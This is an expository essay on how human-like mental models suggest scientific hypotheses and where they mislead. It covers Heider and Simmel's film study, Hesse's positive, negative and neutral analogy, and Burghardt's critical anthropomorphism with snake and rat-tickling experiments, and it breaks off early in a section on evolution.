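# Human-Like Mental Models in Science: How They Suggest Hypotheses and Where They Mislead

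## What it means to picture nature in human terms

Anthropomorphic reasoning means forming beliefs about something nonhuman by analogy with human minds, bodies or senses. A primatologist who supposes that a chimpanzee is sulking reasons this way, as does a biologist who asks what a gene "wants" or a physicist who pictures an electron as a small spinning ball. The resulting picture is a human-like model. Scientists in many fields have taken hypotheses from such models, and some have turned out to be true. The practice still has a poor reputation. *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits* (Bruni, Perconti and Plebe, 2018) describes a widespread feeling that it is a mild vice, easy and pleasant, which an educated adult ought to avoid.

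### Lending a mind and lending a body

People can liken a thing to a human mind, attributing wants, beliefs or feelings to it, or to a human body, attributing bodily and sensory experience to it, such as what it is like to push, swim, see, or share a single "now" with everyone else. Varella (2018), in *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize*, makes a related distinction between finding the human mind in things and finding the human body in them, and observes that many authors reserve the word "anthropomorphism" for the mental kind. Varella's bodily examples mostly involve shape, such as faces in clouds and rocks. The bodily assumptions that matter in physics are harder to spot because the people who make them rarely feel that they are comparing anything with a human being.

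In Newton's physics, two colliding billiard balls exert equal and opposite forces on each other, yet people judge the forces to be unequal. Waldmann and co-workers at the University of Göttingen propose that people reason with a notion of impetus, an internal force that a moving object carries and passes on when it hits something. Even if they are wrong, one would expect people to see the forces as unequal if they learned about force by pushing things, since the effort seems to come entirely from the person pushing.

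Picturing a thing with a human mind and picturing it with a human body tend to fail for different reasons. The first goes wrong mostly because the thing has no mind, or has one unlike a human's. The second goes wrong mostly because the thing differs from a human body in size or speed. Human intuitions about motion come from having a body a metre or two long that moves at a few metres per second, and different effects dominate for a bacterium or for a particle moving close to the speed of light.

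A speaker can also describe something as having goals and choosing means to achieve them, while leaving open whether it thinks. This is an agential description, as when someone says that a chess program is trying to protect its queen.

### A process, and sometimes a mistake

Writers disagree about whether error belongs in the definition of anthropomorphism. Varella describes it as, at its core, a bias towards false positives, a tendency to find the human pattern where there is only a vague resemblance or none. One of Varella's examples is the "sailing" stones of Death Valley, which leave long, nearly straight, parallel tracks, as if each were taking the shortest route to a destination. In fact, thin sheets of melting ice and light winds move the stones. This is a rival explanation, meaning one that accounts for the same observations without the human-like feature. Bruni and colleagues define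 anthropomorphism more neutrally, as an attitude of attributing human psychological features to other entities, whether or not the entities have them.

The neutral definition of anthropomorphism is more useful for science. If the word already means a mistake, nobody can ask whether a given piece of anthropomorphic reasoning is correct. People also overlook the opposite mistake, which is denying that a thing has a human-like feature when it does. That mistake had no name until the primatologist Frans de Waal suggested "anthropodenial" in the late 1990s.

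Bruni and colleagues recount that researchers at the Yerkes Laboratories, a centre for the study of primates, spent two years describing the temperament of their animals without any anthropomorphic terms, as a precaution. The psychologist Donald Hebb reported that this produced a near-endless catalogue of separate acts in which they could find no order, whereas frankly anthropomorphic concepts gave them a workable guide to what the animals would do. This suggests that people who used the human vocabulary were picking out real regularities, though it does not establish that the animals felt what the words imply.

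### Why the human reading comes so easily

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed a roughly two-and-a-half-minute film twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and shuts like a door. The researchers made it by moving cardboard shapes a little at a time on a lit glass plate and photographing each position.

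The 34 people in the first group were asked only to write down what happened. One woman described the film almost entirely as geometry, but even she called the large triangle "he" at the end. The other 33 saw living things, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 students told a connected story. The 36 people in the second group were told to treat the shapes as persons, so the fact that they did proves little, but their agreement is striking. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 said that the disc went into the "house" for safety or out of fear. Half of them described two men fighting over a woman.

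The third group, of 44, had similar instructions but saw the film backwards. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied more. In one, Man struggles with Fate, and in another, a prisoner escapes from an executioner.

Heider and Simmel then worked out which movements led viewers to which interpretations. When the large triangle runs up to the small one and stops on contact, and the small one immediately moves off in the same direction, viewers see a blow, with energy passing from one shape to the other. In the reversed film, they see the small triangle strike the large one. When a shape and the door move together in contact, their movement alone doesn't show which is moving the other, yet every viewer saw the shape push or pull the door. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the rest of the film, in which the door never moves by itself. Context also affects the motives viewers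 see. Two shapes moving in single file look like a chase, or like a leader and a follower, depending on what the viewer already believes about the pair. Viewers attributed both physical force and desires to the cardboard shapes, based on timing, contact and what had happened earlier.

Thirty-five of 36 people judged the character of a piece of cardboard in much the same way. So if several observers agree that an animal is angry, their agreement is weak evidence of anger, because the same cues could have led all of them to the same mistake.

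People do not do this equally at all times, however. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, set out three factors that should strengthen or weaken the tendency:

- **Elicited agent knowledge** is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind, and how well it seems to apply. People's knowledge of themselves is rich and forms early, as *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a framework for research on robots, points out, so they fall back on it when they reason about anything less familiar. Eyes or a voice on an object can be enough to set this off, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an article on Epley's work.
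- **Effectance motivation** is the wish to understand and predict what another agent does. It should grow with uncertainty about the thing and with the importance of predicting it.
- **Sociality motivation** is the desire for company. Earlier work had found that lonely people are readier to credit, say, an alarm clock that runs away from the sleeper with free will. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* reports the same link between loneliness and anthropomorphism in a larger sample of 178 people, and adds that reminding people of a close, supportive relationship weakened the tendency.

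None of these factors shows whether the thing has a mind. Surface likeness alone can trigger the first, and the other two are states of the observer. The second also describes much scientific work, in which a researcher badly wants to predict something poorly understood. One would therefore expect scientists to use human-like pictures where they know least, which is also where the pictures are hardest to check.

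### Finding a hypothesis and justifying it

A picture that comes to mind so readily is not evidence merely because it came to mind, but it may still be useful. Philosophers of science distinguish discovery, or finding a hypothesis, from justification, or giving grounds for it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes uses of analogy in both. In a letter of 1860, Darwin wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding, together with the struggle for existence, made natural selection "in some very slight degree, in itself probable". He then proposed testing whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts. On this reading, which some scholars dispute, the comparison with a human breeder made the hypothesis worth considering, and the rest of its support had to come from the facts.

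The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which an analogy can make a hypothesis plausible. In the stronger sense, the analogy gives the hypothesis some degree of probability, while in the weaker sense it only gives researchers enough reason to investigate. Human-like models usually provide only the weaker kind of plausibility, and a scientist who claims more for them needs to explain what provides the extra support.

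In practice, discovery and justification overlap. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as something like tuning forks, so they searched spectral lines for the frequency patterns that a simple vibrating body would produce. The analogy gave them a hypothesis and also influenced which data they examined. Quantum theory later explained atomic spectra in an entirely different way. Researchers can believe that a model is only helping them to think when it has also given them a blind spot, a possibility they fail to consider or test because the model does not allow for it.

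### Positive, negative and neutral analogy

The philosopher Mary Hesse, in a 1966 book on models and analogies in science, offered a way to record how much of a comparison is known to hold. She listed the features of two systems in two columns, one for the familiar system (the source) and one for the system under study (the target). The positive analogy consists of the features that researchers know the two share, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that researchers have not yet shown the target to have or lack.

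One of Hesse's own examples compared sound with light, pairing loudness with brightness and pitch with colour (Gentner, 2025, *Analogy*). The table shows this comparison roughly as it stood in the early nineteenth century, when physicists were returning to the view that light is a wave.

| Standing at the time | Sound | Light | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Echoes | Reflections | Still holds |
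| Positive | Loud or soft | Bright or dim | Still holds |
| Positive | High or low pitch | One colour or another | Still holds |
| Negative | Cannot cross a space without air | Crosses it | Still a difference |
| Neutral | Rate of vibration sets the pitch | Does rate of vibration set the colour? | Yes |
| Neutral | Waves need a medium, such as air | Do the waves need a medium? | No |

The new hypotheses come from the bottom two rows. In a passage in CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models*, Hesse calls this a main function of a model, because people know more about the familiar thing than about the unfamiliar one and can extend the theory by extending the analogy. Both questions in the table were worth asking, and they had opposite answers. Light crosses a vacuum, which might seem a reason to doubt the last row, but physicists supposed that a subtler medium, the ether, filled the vacuum too.

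Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, counts the ether among the classic failures of analogy and points out how strong the case for it looked. Sound and water waves both had a medium that played a causal part in carrying them, so a general warning against weak analogies would hardly have helped. When Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the earth's motion through the ether in 1887, they took its existence for granted, although it had moved from the neutral list to the positive one without a test of its own.

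Benjamin Franklin had been more careful in 1749. He listed twelve ways in which lightning resembles the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its sulphurous smell. He then noted that pointed objects attract the laboratory fluid. "We do not know whether this property is in lightning," he wrote, and a line later, "Let the experiment be made."

The same columns can compare a person, on the left, with a dog, on the right. Both have eyes, ears and a mammal's nervous system, but the dog has a far keener nose and no speech. Whether the dog misses an absent owner belongs at first to the neutral analogy. An observer who says it does has a hypothesis, and can ask what a dog that missed its owner would do differently from one that was merely bored or hungry. Taking it as fact without asking this treats a neutral item as positive, and denying it without evidence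 treats one as negative. The zoologist Donald Griffin saw the second error in people who dismissed as anthropomorphism any suggestion that an animal might think. He argued that they were assuming the answer to the question under study.

A long positive list does not make the neutral items safe to infer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments, but no one would conclude that congruent lines gather in groups because swans of one colour do. Hesse's remedy was to require a causal connection between the shared features and the inferred one. Norton doubts that any general rule will sort good analogies from bad, and holds that each inference rests on some particular fact about the case. For the dog, an obvious candidate is that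 dogs and people inherited much of their nervous systems from common ancestors. A gene has no nervous system, so if it helps to ask what a gene "wants", there must be a different reason.

A scientist with a human-like model therefore has to keep asking when the model helps and how to notice that it has stopped helping. Whether it helps depends on whether there is a reason for the thing being studied to resemble a person in the respect that matters. For animals, Gordon Burghardt's critical anthropomorphism addresses this by combining human intuition with knowledge of a species' senses, ecology and history to produce testable hypotheses. Johannes Kepler noticed that a human-like model had stopped helping when he replaced the soul in the sun that was supposed to move the planets with a force. Early success is a poor guide to whether a model will keep helping. Niels Bohr's model of the atom,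 in which electrons circle the nucleus rather as planets circle the sun, worked well for hydrogen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it ran into trouble when physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron, where similarities that had been assumed possible but not confirmed turned out not to hold.

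## Drawing a testable hypothesis from a human-like picture

Gordon Burghardt's critical anthropomorphism is an attempt to keep what was useful in a discredited habit, that of interpreting animals by comparison with humans. In 1883 the naturalist George Romanes argued that anyone who sees an ant apparently showing sympathy or rage must either infer a mental state something like the human one or refuse to think about the matter at all. Later psychologists thought this inference far too easy. Wynne (2007), in *What are Animals?*, recounts how they tightened the rules until John B. Watson, who launched behaviourism in 1913, rejected the comparison with human consciousness altogether. Even so, Edward Tolman, a behaviourist who studied rats, wrote in 1938 that he intended to go on imagining how he would behave if he were a rat, and then to look for rules or equations based on what he imagined.

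Burghardt, a psychologist at the University of Tennessee who has worked a good deal on snakes, set out his method in 1985. Romanes had treated the human comparison as a conclusion. Burghardt uses it at the beginning, to produce a guess that an experiment can then refute. In practice the work goes roughly like this:

1. Take the animal's position. Work out what is near it, what could harm it and what has just happened to it.
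2. Correct for its senses and way of life. Take away what only a human would notice or want, and add what this species notices and wants.
3. Ask what one would do or feel in that position.
4. Turn the answer into a prediction about something one can count or time.
5. Say in advance which result would count against the guess.

Romanes left out most of the second step and stopped after the third.

### Correcting for the animal's senses

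In 1909 the biologist Jakob von Uexküll used *Umwelt* for an animal's surroundings as the animal perceives and responds to them, and *Innenwelt* for its inner world. A person and a rattlesnake in the same patch of brush have different Umwelten, partly because the snake has pits between its eyes and nostrils that detect infrared radiation from warm bodies.

Rivas and Burghardt (2002), in *Crotalomorphism*, illustrate this difference with a joke. A researcher watches a lizard change colour to match its background and concludes that it is hiding from predators. Then a rattlesnake frightens the researcher. Blood drains from the researcher's skin, which cools and becomes harder for the snake's heat-sensing pits to distinguish from the cooler background. The snake concludes that people hide from predators by changing temperature. Most scientists would dismiss the snake's reasoning, but the researcher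 reasoned the same way about the lizard, without asking what the lizard's predators can see.

Rivas and Burghardt use the term "anthropomorphism by omission" for the mistake of attributing human senses to an animal by never asking which senses it has. Banning words such as "want" and "fear" would not prevent this mistake, because researchers can make it in technical prose that uses none of them.

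Male fruit flies flap their wings during courtship. Boake and Poulsen (1997) expected males with clipped wings, which could not make the usual sound, to have less success with females, but the clipped males did better than the intact ones. Insects may feel wing vibrations that humans can only hear, and a reviewer pointed out that the lighter stumps might vibrate faster, in which case vibration matters more than sound.

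In a study of cockroaches, the experimenter kept young males and females apart so that they would have no social experience before the tests. Rivas and Burghardt suspect that all the animals were in one room, where they could have smelled each other. They are guessing, because the original paper left the housing unclear, but the question is fair because cockroaches communicate by scent. Burghardt nearly made a similar mistake with garter snakes, which seemed to respond to warning colours. Later data did not show that snakes can tell wavelengths apart, so they may have been responding to contrast.

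Accounting for differences between human and animal senses can also reveal abilities that researchers had missed. Vervet monkeys grunt at each other in social situations. Cheney and Seyfarth found in 1982 that the monkeys distinguish four different signals among these grunts, which researchers had assumed carried no particular meaning because they all sound alike to people.

### Snakes that play dead

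Burghardt used the eastern hognose snake, a North American species, as one of his main examples. When a large animal comes close, the snake raises its head, flattens its neck, hisses and sometimes strikes. If the animal touches it, the snake may writhe violently, defecate, roll onto its back and lie still with its mouth open and its tongue out.

A person playing dead to escape a bear would check whether the bear had gone before getting up. A motionless snake can still see a large shape nearby, so if it is doing something similar, it should stay down longer when a possible predator is present, and longer still when the predator is looking at it. A snake that was simply stunned would recover at about the same rate in each case, so equal recovery times would count against the human-like explanation.

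Burghardt and the herpetologist Harry Greene published experiments of this kind in 1988, using six 13-day-old hatchlings. Woodruff (2025) describes the procedure in *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals*. The experimenter leaned over a snake to within 25 centimetres, touched it ten seconds later, and began stroking it lightly ten seconds after that. If the snake still did not feign death, the experimenter picked it up and gently shook it. All six eventually turned over and lay still. In the first experiment, the snakes recovered with or without a stuffed screech owl present. In the second, the experimenter stared at the snake from a metre away, stood in the same place with eyes averted, or moved out of sight.

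The snakes took longer to crawl away when the owl was there. They also took longer when the experimenter stared than when the experimenter looked elsewhere, and they recovered fastest when nobody was in view. Six animals is a small sample, but the results matched a prediction that could have failed in several ways.

A person playing dead watches the bear but also wants it to believe something false. In 1991 Burghardt argued that the snake, too, wants the predator to believe it is dead, and described its use of subtle visual cues as a kind of mind reading. Woodruff rejects this. The experiment found significant effects only on the period of immobility and the recovery from it. The writhing and gaping, which are the part that looks like deception, did not change reliably with the conditions. A snake can also keep track of a threat without representing what the threat thinks.

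Experiments on other animals support the more modest reading. Chicks stay immobile longer near a stuffed hawk, but for a much shorter time if tape covers the hawk's eyes. A pair of glass eyes alone also prolongs immobility in chicks, and artificial eyes have had the same effect on lizards and blue crabs. Since glass eyes have no beliefs to manipulate, an animal that responds to them may be following something like a rule to keep still while eyes are in view.

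It isn't even clear that looking dead helps. In what seems to be the only published account of a predator's reaction to the full display, a kingsnake attacked and ate the hognose without hesitating. *The Impact of Death Feigning Behaviour on the Survival of Grass Snake* points out that feigning death can work if the predator does not eat its catch straight away. Foxes often store food for later, but of 50 ducks that foxes caught in one study, 29 survived after only going limp, without any elaborate display.

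The human picture led to a correct prediction about what an immobile snake monitors, but it also suggested a motive for which there is little evidence. A scientist who uses this method has to test each part of the picture separately. The chick experiments also came first, and Woodruff describes the snake study as a replication, so someone who had read about the chicks could have predicted the result without imagining being a snake.

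### Rats that chirp when tickled

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp had a better claim to have made progress by thinking about people. In the late 1990s he had just finished a controlled study of rough-and-tumble play in humans, which involved plenty of laughter. He knew that young rats at play make short chirps at around 50 kilohertz, far above the human hearing limit of roughly 20 kilohertz. *Rats Laugh, but Not Like Humans* (Bering, 2012) quotes Panksepp recalling that he had the "insight" (perhaps delusion) that the chirps might have some ancestral relationship to laughter. The next morning he asked an undergraduate assistant to "come tickle some rats with me".

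Tickling is the easiest way to make a small child laugh, so if the comparison holds, tickling should make a young rat chirp. The researchers had to adapt both the tickling and the listening to rats. They heard the chirps with a bat detector, a device that picks up ultrasound. *Rat tickling*, a systematic review of the technique, describes its two main components as contact with the back of the neck and a "pin" in which the hand presses on the rat's stomach, movements that copy the way young rats play with each other.

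*Laughing Rats?* (Panksepp and Burgdorf, 2010; reprinted from a 1999 account) reports a series of experiments, each of which could have contradicted the researchers' hypothesis. In the first, they tickled 31 young rats while a listener who did not know the experimental conditions counted the chirps. Tickling the whole body produced the most chirps, followed by the front of the back and then the rear, and every kind of tickling produced more than no tickling. At about six weeks of age, rats that had made more playful contacts with a partner's back the day before also chirped more when tickled, with a correlation of about 0.5. Two weeks later the correlation had disappeared, which the researchers attributed to the changes in play that follow puberty.

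Age made a large difference. Six males aged 17 days averaged 48 chirps in 15 seconds of tickling, while six males aged seven to nine months averaged 15 chirps.

Children who are tickled soon start laughing when an adult just wiggles a finger at them. To test whether rats learn to expect tickling in a similar way, the experimenter dipped a hand in coffee grounds to give it a distinctive smell, followed the rat with it for 15 seconds, and then tickled the rat. Over repeated trials, the rats chirped more and more at the hand before the tickling started. Another group was exposed to the same hand and tickled in the same way, but with a 15-second gap in between. These rats chirped more than untickled ones, but their chirping didn't clearly increase from trial to trial. The response to the hand was therefore partly general excitement and partly a learned expectation of tickling.

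If tickling were unpleasant, rats should avoid the hand that tickles them. Panksepp and Burgdorf put 21 rats, one at a time, in the corner of a box with the hand in the opposite corner, and tickled any rat that came within two inches. The average time to reach the hand fell from 19.2 seconds on the first trial to 6.9 seconds on the fifth. This result is not conclusive, since young rats might also move faster as they got used to the box, and the researchers describe no untickled group that went through the same trials. Other observations also suggest that the rats did not find tickling unpleasant. The 22-kilohertz calls that adult rats make in fear or defeat were rare during tickling, and in more than a thousand episodes, no young rat threatened or seriously bit the bare hand.

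If the chirping is like laughter, fear should suppress it. Putting 30 milligrams of cat fur in the bedding sharply reduced the chirping, as did bright light. Mild hunger did not reduce it and may have slightly increased it.

The researchers also tested whether the chirps were just a reaction to being touched. Gentle touch did not set off the vigorous chirping, and holding a rat by the scruff of the neck strongly inhibited it. They then tested whether tickling satisfies the same appetite as play. After 15 minutes of tickling, pairs of young rats played less with each other, as they do when they have already played enough. Holding rats snugly in a foam pillow attached to a vibrator did not reduce their play.

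*Nature* rejected the paper in September 1997. One reviewer was enthusiastic, while another described "an interesting idea accompanied by some rather bad experiments". The individual experiments do have weaknesses, mainly small groups, but together they confirmed several different predictions. A rival explanation has to account for the chirps, the eager approach, the effect of cat smell and the drop in later play. "A reaction to touch" explains only the chirps. An explanation based on play and reward, without feelings, accounts for the results much better.

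In later work, *Rat 50 kHz calls reflect graded tickling-induced positive emotion*, Hinchcliffe, Mendl and Robinson (2020) point out that people find tickling partly unpleasant, and that a person's laughter does not show how pleasant they find it. Rats also differ in how they respond to tickling. Using a separate test of whether an experience was positive for the animal, the researchers found that the 50-kilohertz calls do give a graded measure of positive emotion. In this respect the calls are more informative than human laughter. Someone who assumed that the two sounds match in every way would have expected the calls to be a poor measure.

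The idea still leads to new experiments. In *Positive emotional contagion by laughter-like 50-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations in rats*, Bartsoen, Vloeberghs and colleagues (2026) developed a method of playing recorded calls to rats to study whether a good mood passes from one to another. Whether rats find anything funny is not known, so it remains in Hesse's neutral analogy. Panksepp thought this could be tested, for instance by seeing whether a rat chirps when a cat that has tormented it falls into a trap, though he did not recommend the experiment.

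### Kidney cells and the spacing effect

Nikolay Kukushkin, Thomas Carew and their co-workers at New York University started from a fact about human memory and found something in kidney cells. Unlike a rat, a kidney cell has no brain or childhood, so there is little to gain from imagining oneself in its place.

In the nineteenth century Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and recorded how quickly he forgot them. He found that he remembered material longer when he spread his study over several sessions than when he crammed the same amount into one. Psychologists now call this the spacing effect. Biologists later saw it in many animals, and Kukushkin and Carew studied it in the sea slug *Aplysia*. It even appears in neurons grown in a dish, which respond more to several spaced pulses of stimulation than to one long pulse of the same total length.

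In *Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells*, the team explains the step from there to other cells. A neuron that stores a memory usually has no direct contact with the outside world. It receives chemicals in a pattern over time, and the memory is a lasting change that the pattern causes. Other cells also receive chemicals in patterns, and biologists already knew that some of these cells change as a result. For example, insulin-producing cells that receive two 20-minute pulses of glucose, 20 minutes apart, release about twice as much insulin during the second. The researchers wanted to know how small a difference in timing such a cell could detect.

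The researchers modified two lines of human cells, one from kidney and one from a neuroblastoma, a tumour of immature nerve cells. Both lines made a glowing protein whenever a "memory gene" that neurons also use was active. The researchers then gave the cells pulses of chemicals chosen to activate the parts of the cell that are usually active in neurons during learning.

One three-minute pulse switched the gene on, but the effect died away within a couple of hours. Four such pulses, ten minutes apart, produced only a slightly stronger response at first, but it lasted almost unchanged for at least 24 hours. The key test of the spacing effect compared the four pulses with a single 12-minute pulse, which had the same total length. If a cell responds only to the total amount of chemical, the two should give the same result. The long pulse activated the gene less strongly and had a weaker effect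 on several cell components that help form memories in neurons.

In PsyPost's *Neuroscientists just discovered memory processes in non brain cells*, Kukushkin responds to reporters who had put "memory" in quotation marks. He says the memory is "literally the same process", not a metaphor, and has the same evolutionary roots and use. Others are more guarded. *Engineering Basal Cognition*, a 2026 paper on gene circuits that perform simple kinds of learning, describes cells that "seem to retain" information better after spaced exposure, under controlled conditions. Quanta Magazine's *What Can a Cell Remember* (2025) calls the study provocative and places Kukushkin in a small but enthusiastic group of researchers.

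The experiment gives good evidence that these cells respond to the timing of a signal as well as its total amount. It gives weaker evidence that they have memory in the everyday sense, because the researchers measured the glow of an engineered protein, not whether a kidney cell does its job differently because of what happened the day before. They also chose both the gene and the chemicals for their part in neural learning, so they were looking where they had most reason to expect a likeness. This makes the finding less surprising, but it also makes the original guess more reasonable, because both kinds of cell were known to share the machinery involved.

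Kukushkin's group made little use of the third step of Burghardt's procedure, asking what one would do or feel. They took a measured regularity in human memory and asked whether it also occurred elsewhere, without having to suppose that the cell was trying to learn. The human-like language, in which cells "count" to four, mostly came afterwards.

### Wynne's objection

Clive Wynne, a psychologist then at the University of Florida, thinks that students of animal behaviour should give up all anthropomorphism, including the careful kinds. His main objection is that it brings back mentalism, the practice of explaining behaviour by inner states such as beliefs and regrets. In his view, such states are private, so nobody can study them objectively, and explanations that use them ultimately appeal to causes outside the physical world. He also argues that explaining an animal's action by remorse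 commits the nominalist fallacy of supposing that naming a thing explains it. A lesser objection is that the word "anthropomorphism" has stood for an error since medieval theologians condemned people for giving human qualities to God.

Wynne's example is the dog that cringes when its owner comes home to something broken, which many owners interpret as remorse. Wynne has noticed that puppies don't cringe at damage until someone has scolded them for it, and that a sensitive dog may cringe even when its owner knows it didn't do the damage. This suggests Pavlovian conditioning, in which the sight of a broken object triggers a submissive posture because a scolding has followed it before. If so, other known effects of conditioning should appear too, such as blocking, in which an animal learns little about a new signal when it arrives together with an old one that already predicts the outcome.

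In *Critical Anthropomorphism, Uncritical Anthropocentrism, and Naïve Nominalism*, Burghardt (2007) replies that this confuses a way of finding hypotheses with a way of explaining behaviour. Calling something a conditioned stimulus does not explain it either, and Wynne had offered the conditioning account of the dog without any formal data. Burghardt also denies that talk of mental processes must involve anything supernatural, since Darwin and Griffin both discussed animal minds as part of the material world. He says critics should look at the experiments and explanations, not at how someone got the idea.

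Burghardt has the stronger argument on the narrow question of where hypotheses may come from. Wynne grants that psychologists who study people sometimes get hypotheses from introspection and then test them, and objects only that the practice is riskier across species. That risk is a reason for stricter tests. Wynne's example also weakens the claim that remorse is untestable. A dog that regretted breaking a vase should cringe when it has broken one and not when the cat has. Wynne's observation that innocent dogs cringe is evidence against remorse because it contradicts this prediction.

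Wynne's argument is stronger when applied to what happens after the test. Suppose a rat chirps when tickled and hurries back for more. A scientist may want to add that the rat feels joy, which can seem to explain the behavior when it only summarizes it. Wynne's criticism would apply to Panksepp's comparison with laughter if it had only redescribed chirps that everyone knew about, but the comparison also predicted things that nobody had looked for.

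The two sides may disagree less than their tone suggests. Wynne approves of a method that William Timberlake, a psychologist at Indiana University, calls theromorphism. A researcher studying a lioness takes her point of view "as a lioness, not a human", using evidence about her senses, physiology and behaviour. Burghardt challenged Wynne to find an essential difference between this and critical anthropomorphism. One difference is that Burghardt allows researchers to ask "what would I do?", while Timberlake tries to avoid the question.

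Frydrychowski (2025), in *Anthropomorphization as a method of working with indirect data*, defends the question by comparing it with work on fossils. In 1993 palaeontologists in the Gobi Desert found a large feathered dinosaur, *Citipati*, lying over a nest with its limbs folded like those of a brooding bird. Nobody can watch a living *Citipati* brood, but comparing the fossil with living birds gave them hypotheses about how the dinosaur cared for its young. Frydrychowski suggests treating humans as one more species in such comparisons, with no special status. Researchers would then also have to ask each time whether another species makes a better comparison than humans.

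### Does the method find more than its rivals?

Burghardt's reply shows that a scientist may take a hypothesis from anywhere, but not that imagining oneself as the animal is a good way to find one, which matters when a laboratory has time for only one experiment. Blumberg (2007) argues in *Anthropomorphism and Evidence* that if the practice helps scientists predict behaviour or find fruitful hypotheses, those who use it openly should demonstrably do better than those who do not. Blumberg suspects that its usefulness is an illusion. The scientists who praise it have years of training with animals, and that training may explain their success.

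Blumberg compares the successes to dreams that seem to predict the future, since people talk about the dream that came true and forget the others. Suppose one group of researchers draws 200 hypotheses from human-like pictures, of which 20 survive testing, and another draws 50 from theories of conditioning, of which 15 survive. Counting only the successes favours the first method, by 20 to 15, even though only 10 per cent of its hypotheses survived, against 30 per cent for the second. The first method might still be worth using if nobody would otherwise have thought of its 20 successful hypotheses, but one would need to know about the 180 failures to judge whether the effort was justified. The examples of hognose snakes and tickled rats are subject to the same selection, since people retell them largely because the predictions held.

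Timberlake (2007), in *Anthropomorphism Revisited*, recommends using the scoring method of signal detection, which psychologists use to measure how well people detect a faint signal. An observer who says that an animal has a certain goal or feeling scores a hit if it does and a false alarm if it does not. Failing to attribute a goal or feeling that the animal does have is a miss. It is hard to settle who decides the right answer for mental states, but researchers can score predictions about behaviour this way without much trouble.

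Misses are easy to overlook because they are hypotheses that never occurred to anyone. Blumberg gives the example of a mother rat that has to nurse her pups in the burrow, which drains her of water and nutrients, while food and water lie outside among predators. A person might suggest going out while the predators sleep, or hoarding food near the nest. Instead, the mother licks her pups' genitals and anus and swallows their urine and faeces, which returns some of the fluid and minerals to her. Few people would have thought of this by putting themselves in her place, perhaps partly because of disgust. Burghardt could answer that the second step should have changed what counts as disgusting, but in practice a researcher can only correct for the differences that come to mind.

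Other methods have also succeeded. Ethologists, who studied animals' natural behaviour from the 1930s onwards, varied the object a gull chick pecks at, one feature at a time, and found what makes the chick beg. A chick will beg repeatedly from a striped knitting needle moved back and forth. Timberlake altered the standard rat maze piece by piece and found that rats search its arms efficiently without the usual food at the ends. The edges of the arms, which a rat can feel with its whiskers, seem to matter more than the food. Imagining oneself hungry in a maze would probably not have suggested this.

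Some evidence exists on how scientists and animal keepers think as they work, but much of it concerns analogy in general. Hebb's 1946 report on the Yerkes chimpanzees is the most direct evidence on anthropomorphism. Emotional terms let the staff describe each animal's peculiarities quickly, and a newcomer who knew these could handle the chimpanzees more safely. Timberlake has noticed something similar among farmers, who call their cows bossy, wary or stubborn and whose living depends on predicting the animals' behavior. However, Hebb did not report how many predictions were right or wrong, and knowing which chimpanzee is likely to bite is different from discovering something new about chimpanzees.

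Elinor Ochs, Patrick Gonzales and Sally Jacoby recorded a university physics group in the 1990s and found physicists speaking as if they were the thing under study. "When I come down I'm in the domain state," one said, where "coming down" means lowering the temperature of a magnetic material. The speakers often traced a path on a graph with a hand as they talked, as though travelling along it. This is bodily anthropomorphic reasoning, used during real research. The recordings show that physicists use such talk to work through a problem together, but not whether they would have done worse without it.

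John Clement asked ten people with advanced technical training to think aloud about an unfamiliar problem. They had to say which of two springs stretches further under the same weight if the springs are alike except that the coils of one are twice as wide. Many of them invented analogies, such as a long and a short rod that bend under a weight, and they did so more often by altering the original problem than by being reminded of something else. Most of this bears on analogy in general, since neither rods nor springs are human-like. Some of Clement's other work involves a more human-like picture, in which people considering where best to push a heavy wheel up a hill would imagine the effort and move their hands as if pushing. They used imagined effort in place of a calculation, and it can give wrong answers as well as right ones.

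Kevin Dunbar kept the closest thing to the record Blumberg wants, though it covers analogies of all kinds. He recorded meetings in molecular biology laboratories and counted 99 analogies in 16 of them. Nearly all compared one biological system with another, such as two viruses or two genes. Only two came from outside biology, and the scientists used those to explain something, not to form a hypothesis. If comparisons from outside biology were an important everyday source of ideas in these laboratories, one would expect more of them. But Dunbar may have missed some human-like pictures, because a biologist who says a protein "wants" to bind may not seem to be making an analogy.

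Dunbar also found that the scientists had trouble recalling which analogies they had used. So scientists forget the comparisons that led nowhere, and they can also forget the ones that worked once they have a result and no longer need them. None of these four bodies of work compared how productive human-like pictures and other sources of hypotheses are. To do so, researchers would have to record where each hypothesis came from before testing it, and keep the records of those that failed.

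## Judging whether a thing has reason to behave like a person: the case of evolution

Nobody has kept such a record, so a scientist with a human-like model needs another way to decide how seriously to take it. One way is to ask, before running any experiment, why the thing being modelled should resemble a person. It may share ancestors with humans and have inherited some of the same machinery. It may come from a process that keeps whatever serves some end, as natural selection keeps traits that help an organism leave descendants. Or people may have made it by copying human behaviour, as when engineers train a language model on human writing.

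Common descent supports a likeness in mechanism, while selection supports a likeness in results. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Okasha (2022) argues that if inner representations cause much of what people do, there is every reason to allow that they do so in some other animals, whose nervous systems are similar and have the same origin. This argument is stronger for a chimpanzee than for a bee. The argument from selection can apply even to things with no nervous system, because it doesn't depend on how the result is produced. For example, a person who wanted to go unseen on snow would wear white, and selection has made polar bears white without any bear choosing it.

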